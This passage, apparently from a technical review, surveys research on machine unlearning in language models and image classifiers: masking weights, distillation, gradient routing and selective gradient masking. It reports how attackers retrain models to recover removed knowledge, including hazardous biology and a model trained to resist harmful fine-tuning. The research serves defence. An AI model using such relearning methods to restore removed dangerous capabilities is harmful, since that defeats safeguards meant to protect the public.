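Recovering a fact shows that masking left something of it in the model, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed. For example, suppose a third version of the model has a separate readout weight for each of the 64 facts, and the attacker retrains each masked model on 32 facts.

| What the mask zeroes | Facts still in the weights | Held-out facts that return |
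|---|---|---|
| One shared readout | 64 | 32 of 32 |
| 64 separate readouts | 64 | 0 of 32 |
| 64 fact weights | 0 | 0 of 32 |

Retraining on the attacker's facts repairs the shared readout, so the held-out facts return too. When each fact has its own readout, retraining repairs only the 32 readouts that the attacker's facts use. The other 32 facts remain in the model, but the test gives the same result as if they had been removed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit and expect that their test might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

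The attack may also be too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models, and even a model that had never seen the forget set learned nothing from it. Another optimiser ruined every model's general performance, so neither setting shows which method is robust. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded that their retraining was too weak to test the CounterFact edits, where it recovered almost nothing.

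Deeb and Roger searched extensively over learning rates and training lengths, as a thorough attacker would, to fine-tune a model that its developers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. The model became as accurate as the original model did after the same kind of training.

### What happened when researchers retrained masked models

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then zeroed half of the neurons, choosing those whose average activity differed most between place names and other words, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

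| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After losing nearly all of its ability, DistilBERT regained most of it in two passes through the training data. Before the mask, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining an earlier layer did. The neurons that took over tended to be ones that had already responded to similar words. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between what a neuron responded to before and after retraining isn't yet clear.

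The experiment shows that a concept can return in other neurons, so zeroing the neurons that currently represent it gives no lasting protection. It doesn't show how much knowledge remained after masking, because the retraining data taught the whole task again and there was no comparison model that had never learned it. The random control also raises doubts about the DistilGPT2 result. Zeroing random neurons did more damage than zeroing the chosen ones, and the randomly damaged model gained more in the first two passes (0.111 compared with 0.069). Lo and colleagues emphasise that the randomly damaged model was still further from its original score.

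Other masking studies went less far or asked a different question:

| Study | What it zeroed | Retraining afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Single weights | Whole model, on question answering | Most of the lost accuracy returned |
| Orgad and colleagues | Single weights | On 30 harmful examples | Harmful answers largely returned |
| Sondej and colleagues | Neurons or single weights | On the forget set | Not robust |
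| Guo and colleagues | Single weights | None reported | Masks tested only before retraining |

Orgad and colleagues say that erasing knowledge is not their goal. Guo and colleagues' recovery figures of 20 and 63 percent come from fine-tuned models. The results above for memorised text and attention heads come from models that nobody had retrained, so they can't show whether the knowledge was gone.

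Sondej and colleagues tried hundreds of variations on unlearning and found that retraining typically restored the lost ability immediately. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* lists ablating weights by importance among the methods that failed in this way. Their baseline was the original model after the same retraining. This baseline shows how much an unlearning method achieved, but testing whether any knowledge remained requires comparison with a model that never had it. They say Deeb and Roger's test would be needed to settle that question. None of the masking studies in the table combined independent held-out facts with a baseline model that was never trained on the knowledge.

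Anyone who runs that test on a mask must also decide whether retraining may change the zeroed weights. Keeping them at zero tests whether the rest of the network can express the facts. Letting them change is closer to what an attacker would do.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If old weights keep old knowledge, one solution is to discard them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that training a model to behave as if it lacked some knowledge isn't enough to remove that knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised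 model trained to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the oracle. The results were the same for arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

No test of the models' answers before retraining could have revealed this difference, because the answers were nearly the same. The design also works for skills such as Korean, which can't be split into independent facts, because the oracle shows how fast a model learns the skill with no prior knowledge of it.

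Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Distillation, which trains a new network to copy such a model's outputs, made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that doesn't affect them. Distillation helped less when the unlearning was worse. In arithmetic, for example, RMU left accuracy at only 62 percent on the operations to keep and 6.8 percent on those to forget.

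Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.212. Higher values of α made the model slower to relearn but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of training on filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

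The method also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 5 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off in this test. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training did.

They didn't distil masked models. Going by the argument, distillation should work if the mask really changes the model's behaviour. A mask that blocks only one format would be a poor starting point, because the new network would copy the answers the masked model still gives in other formats if the distillation text included questions in those formats.

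## Does unlearning work better when it is confined to selected weights?

Most of the masks described so far set weights to zero. Unlearning methods more often use an update mask, which freezes all but the chosen weights during training. If a known set of weights holds the knowledge, training only those weights should remove that knowledge without affecting the model's other abilities.

An early test of this idea came from model editing, where researchers replace one fact with another. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether edits worked best in the layers that causal tracing favoured. They found that the tracing results did not predict where editing would work best. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, point out that this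 study covered a single localization method and one-off edits. They carried out a broader test on unlearning by fine-tuning. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who distilled unlearned models.)

### Chosen weights against random weights

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum,

M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

where mᵢ is the activity of one hidden neuron and vᵢ, its value vector, is the list of weights through which that neuron adds to the layer's output. Earlier research suggests that these vectors encode much of a model's factual knowledge, so Lee and colleagues used masks that select whole value vectors.

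They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and tried to make the models forget 10 percent of it. They ranked the value vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B with three published methods. The first, Activations, multiplies a neuron's activity by the length of its value vector, much as Wanda multiplies inputs by weights. WAGLE starts from the first-order score w·g on the forget set and adjusts it for interference with the retain set. MemFlex selects vectors whose forget-set gradient is large and not too closely aligned with their retain-set gradient. They trained the top 10 percent of vectors from each method with negative preference optimisation, and trained a random 10 percent the same way for comparison.

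To compare the results fairly, Lee and colleagues mixed each unlearned model with the original in different proportions, as Wang and colleagues had done, and plotted forgetting against retention. Their first score is the area under that curve. The second is TOFU's measure of forgetting, taken when general utility has dropped to 95 percent of its original level. Higher is better for both scores, and the values of the second are negative here.

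| Vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forgetting at 95% utility | OLMo, area | OLMo, forgetting at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in every column. When Lee and colleagues trained only 5 percent of the vectors, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection (0.526 versus 0.521) but a worse score at 95 percent utility. They got the same result with a different unlearning objective.

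WAGLE was designed to rank individual weights, so averaging its scores over whole vectors may have put it at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues also ran it in its original form, which trains the top 80 percent of individual weights, but training a random 80 percent still did better on both scores. This test is weak, though, because any two masks of that size share most of their weights.

The three methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones:

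1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. Ideal unlearning would return to this model.
2. Pick 10 percent of the value vectors at random, and train only these on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training those same vectors. This is the "oracle" condition.
4. In another copy of the model from step 2, unlearn by training a different random 10 percent.

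They repeated this with four unlearning objectives and five random seeds on both models. Two scores for each combination of model and objective gave 16 comparisons of averages. The oracle did better in nine and the other vectors in seven, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. High p-values don't establish that the two conditions are equal, but the average area never differed by more than 0.007 between them, while the choice of objective changed it by more than 0.1.

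All four objectives specify what the model should output or represent, not what values the weights should take. Lee and colleagues wondered whether this made knowing where the facts were stored less useful than it could be. They tried a more direct objective, training each MLP layer's output to match that of the model from step 1. Training vectors that had never held the facts matched those outputs about as well as training the ones that had. Lee and colleagues conclude that successful unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights.

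### Cancelling a fact instead of erasing it

Unlearning can succeed even when it trains the wrong weights. Suppose the earlier model with 64 yes-or-no facts now outputs (1 + v)·sᵢ, where sᵢ stores answer i as before and v is a weight elsewhere that starts at zero. Unlearning can make the output zero for every question by setting every sᵢ to zero, which erases the answers, or by setting v to −1, which leaves them stored.

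Suppose an attacker retrains both models on question 1 alone, in very small steps, with all weights free to change. In the first model, only the answer to question 1 returns. In the second, v rises from −1 to about −0.21, and all the other answers also return with the right sign, at 79 percent of their original strength.

Lee and colleagues measured what their models forgot and retained, but they don't report trying to retrain the models afterwards. Their results therefore don't show whether unlearning at the true location is harder to reverse.

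They also planted the facts in random vectors, which removes any structure that natural storage may have. Guo and colleagues found that, for facts learned in pretraining, training the fact-lookup layers made unlearning more robust than training layers chosen by output tracing. There is no reason to expect planted facts to depend on the lookup layers in the same way.

### Saliency masks in image classifiers

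SalUn, an influential unlearning method for image models, uses an update mask. It ranks weights by the absolute size of their gradient on the forget set and trains only the highest-ranked ones. This training teaches the network random wrong labels for the forget set and the correct labels for everything else. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* reports a July 2026 experiment that separates the effect of the mask from the effect of the training.

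The researchers made a ResNet-18 network forget one image class at a time. They tested all ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset and ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with three random seeds. They compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the rest of the training the same. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three conditions.

They then tested whether the class was still recognisable from the network's internal features. In the main test, they averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes.

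| Network | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Never trained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

The researchers decided in advance to treat differences of less than 5 points as unimportant. They used an equivalence test, which can confirm that a difference is that small. Passing this test is stronger evidence than a high p-value. All three conditions passed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the results varied too much between classes to tell whether the conditions were equivalent.

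A linear probe on the internal features gave equivalent results on both datasets. The equivalence on CIFAR-100 depends on this probe, which isn't very sensitive. On CIFAR-10, it identified 98.0 percent of images from the forgotten class in SalUn's network, but also 91.8 percent in a network that had never seen the class.

Before unlearning, the recovery rate on CIFAR-10 was 94.3 percent, so none of the three conditions removed much. The experiment is good evidence that choosing weights by saliency can't fix a training objective that leaves the class intact, but weaker evidence about how much a good mask could help an objective that works.

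The researchers attribute the result to where the gradient was located. On CIFAR-10, before any mask was applied, about 92 percent of the squared forget-set gradient lay in the network's last two blocks and output layer, so every mask acted mainly on those layers. But at ResNet-18's standard layer sizes, those layers also hold about 94 percent of the weights. Per weight, the gradient there was no stronger on average than in the early layers, and a random mask would also place about 94 percent of its entries there. The masks probably did act on similar parts of the network, but perhaps more because those layers are large than because the gradient was concentrated there.

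SalUn's masks were also barely specific to the class they were meant for. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes shared 39.7 percent of the weights selected by either one. The overlap with a mask computed from the retained classes was almost the same, at 39.5 percent. The overlap expected by chance is 33.3 percent. Ranking weights by the diagonal Fisher score selected nearly the same weights as SalUn and led to the same recovery rate.

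In a further test, the researchers froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, so the network could stop predicting the class without any change to its late weights. On CIFAR-100, however, 59.0 percent of the forgotten images could be recovered from the features, compared with 25.5 percent for SalUn. The location of the trained weights therefore affected the internal features, though it barely changed the answers. It did not affect the linear probe in this way, which could still separate the forgotten class about as well as before.

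These results transfer only in part to language models. The researchers tested no transformers and say that other architectures may distribute the gradient differently. The blocks of a typical language model are all the same size, so a random mask spreads evenly over the model's depth, while a mask based on gradients may not. Forgetting a whole image class also differs from forgetting single facts. The most direct evidence on language models still comes from Lee and colleagues, who also found no advantage for weights chosen by attribution but tested mainly the models' outputs.

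### LACUNA: checking edits against a known location

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, released in July 2026, to measure whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the unwanted information. They divided 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. The eligible weights were all except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

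The training mixture held 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Training on the ordinary text could change any weight, which helped the models keep their general abilities. Boglioni and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights and an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion this way. They then used 150 of the invented people to train the last two blocks to answer direct questions, and built the tests from the remaining 1,050.

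The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. For each kind of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 people whose details the model had memorised. Half came from the three groups the model should forget, and half from the three it should remember. The weights to change are therefore the 15 percent assigned to the groups it should forget.

They compared four methods:

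- SimNPO, a successor to negative preference optimisation, can change any weight.
- AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of a few early and middle MLP layers, which earlier work chose with the help of causal tracing. It restricts the changes to directions that should leave other facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train.
- OracleGrad receives the true forget mask and trains only those weights. Its loss is gradient difference, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

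To score localization, they gave every weight a number based on how the method had changed it. They then calculated the ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the true mask has a higher number than a randomly chosen weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and three outside it changed by 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Pairing each inside weight with each outside weight gives six pairs. The inside weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect method scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

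Boglioni and colleagues scored the weights in several ways. Some scores used the size of the change to each weight, some measured whether that change reversed the one made when the model learned the details, and others compared it with the change the same method made to a control model. For each method, they reported results from whichever score gave the highest AUC.

The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The second and third columns show the share of each answer's tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

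| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses and keep the rest, but its changes were almost unrelated to where the addresses were stored. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only certain parts of the model, so Boglioni and colleagues also calculated the AUC within those parts. The AUC there was no better.

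In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO's AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516, depending on the kind of detail, and the oracle's was about 0.91. SimNPO also did far more general damage, lowering MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5. However, SimNPO was better at making the model forget phone numbers. The model still predicted 1.1 percent of their tokens after SimNPO, compared with 11.0 percent after the oracle.

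### Did the oracle remove more?

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about another set of invented people, whose details it had memorised and the unlearning had not targeted. The training data contained none of the forgotten answers, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. After this retraining, they prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had at least one detail leaked.

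The oracle leaked the fewest people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked large parts of the forget set. This fits the idea that unlearning removes information when it is applied at the right location and otherwise only hides it. But the oracle and SimNPO were equally resistant for phone and driving licence numbers. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, despite an AUC of 0.5. That model leaked less in general, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether it was more robust or their attack was too simple.

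The oracle method can't change weights outside the mask, so its high AUC isn't evidence of anything. The AUC can still be below 1 if some weights inside the mask also stay the same, because ties count as half. For example, if 17 percent of those weights didn't change, the AUC based on the size of the change would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

More seriously, the oracle differs from SimNPO in its loss as well as its mask. Boglioni and colleagues report no run that used the oracle's loss on a random mask of the same size, or on all the weights, so some of the oracle's success could come from its loss or from training fewer weights. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control, but without a retraining attack like the one Boglioni and colleagues used. An experiment that combined the two would use the same loss to unlearn at the true location in one copy of a LACUNA model and at a random location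 in another, then attack both copies.

The design also makes selective forgetting easier than it might be in practice, because the forget set and the retain set always hold different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other. Boglioni and colleagues chose this because some methods forgot poorly when both sets held the same kind.

Models may also store planted information differently from information from ordinary training, which uses no mask to confine what a model learns about one person. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in a small set of weights, in which case even a perfect localisation method could not find one. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorisation to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

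### Putting knowledge in chosen weights from the start

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, had already trained models this way. Their method applies a different mask to the gradient for each piece of training data. If a layer produces activities a, gradient routing replaces them with

m⊙a + (1 − m)⊙[a]_stop,

where "stop" again marks a term that training treats as a constant. The two terms add up to a, so the model's output doesn't change. But the gradient passes only through the units where m is 1. With m = (1, 0), for example, the example being processed can teach the weights that feed the first unit, but not those that feed the second.

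To use this for unlearning, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a model before training. During training, they used selected words in the forget set to update mainly these neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights that learned to write children's stories. The forget set was the 20 percent of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They compared routing with three alternatives, including RMU and a model retrained without the stories labelled as part of the forget set. They also varied the share of forget stories that were labelled, because in practice developers rarely find every harmful document.

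When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability than filtering the data and retraining did, both before and after the researchers further trained the models on 64 forget stories. But routing also did more harm to performance on the other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of routed data. When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most robust method, and routing was only about as robust as RMU after Cloud and colleagues adjusted for the general damage routing had caused.

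Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage when labels are missing to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned something from labelled stories, they also help predict similar unlabelled ones. This reduces the model's errors on those stories, so training does less to teach the same thing to the rest of the model. In a separate model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the internal representation. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

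They next used the method to try to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair it. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two texts from the biology part of WMDP and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The table shows how far the loss on new text was above its original level.

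| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology. Biology became the worse affected only after the repair, which restored most of the performance on ordinary text. Final perplexity was about 20 percent above its original level on biology and 3 percent above it on ordinary text. The effect on biology was nearly as large without the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But an increase of 20 percent is modest, and the attacker had only two texts. Cloud and colleagues also say that the results are sensitive to the choice of data, location and mask strength, which makes it hard to balance forgetting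 against retention.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues presented an improved version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt describe the method and closely follow the original set-up in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026). They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7 percent of the tokens. In each of the 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. These hold about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7 percent of the model.

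The method treats the training text in three ways:

| Text | When the model makes its prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All weights active | Biology weights only |
| A random 10% of other text | Biology weights set to zero | All except the biology weights |
| The remaining 90% of other text | All weights active | All weights |

The method in the second row applies an ablation mask during training, so the model learns to process other subjects without its biology weights. Gradient routing has no equivalent step, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged during training. In the original method, developers set the biology weights to zero after training. Masking them during training should reduce the kind of damage to performance on ordinary text that Cloud and colleagues saw after deletion.

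Both methods require a developer to decide what to isolate before or during training, so they can't be applied to knowledge already spread across an existing model's weights.

### Entanglement and the cost of forgetting

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking but left the biology weights in place. They tested whether biology is easier to unlearn in a model that represents it more separately from other subjects. Removing one subject should do more damage to another if the two are "entangled", meaning that they share much of the model's internal structure. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, but not the model itself.

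The researchers trained six models on the same text. One had only ordinary training, and the others used selective gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps. To measure entanglement, the researchers compared the models' final internal representations of biology articles with those of other articles. On three measures, the two sets of representations were further apart in models with a larger share of masked training. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent.

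They then applied three unlearning methods to each model, none of which used any information about the reserved weights. They measured changes in loss from each model's starting point because the models started with different losses. The table compares the least entangled models with the ordinary one after the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other subjects in the ordinary model, relative to the least entangled ones |
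|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology, especially where the model is confident, and lowers it on other text | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Disrupts internal representations of biology | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence | Trains on other text while pushing all the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times as much |

For weight divergence, the uncertainty ranges of the six models overlapped, so the difference is less certain. That method doesn't use the biology text, which may be why separating the subjects helped it less. For RMU, the damage was very small in every model, so a fourfold difference matters less in practice than it does for gradient ascent.

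Wybitul and colleagues also tested the models on subjects close to biology, such as medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did not explicitly protect. Performance fell more on these than on distant subjects. With gradient ascent and weight divergence, the less entangled models again did better, while the results for RMU were unclear.

The comparison holds the data and the unlearning methods constant, which improves on earlier evidence. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. An obvious candidate is where the models store biology knowledge, since selective gradient masking is designed to concentrate it in a small set of reserved weights. An unlearning method that can change any weight might do less damage in such a model because most of the gradient from biology data falls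 on those weights. Measuring how much each method changed the reserved weights, as Boglioni and colleagues did with their masks, would help show whether location or entanglement explains the result.
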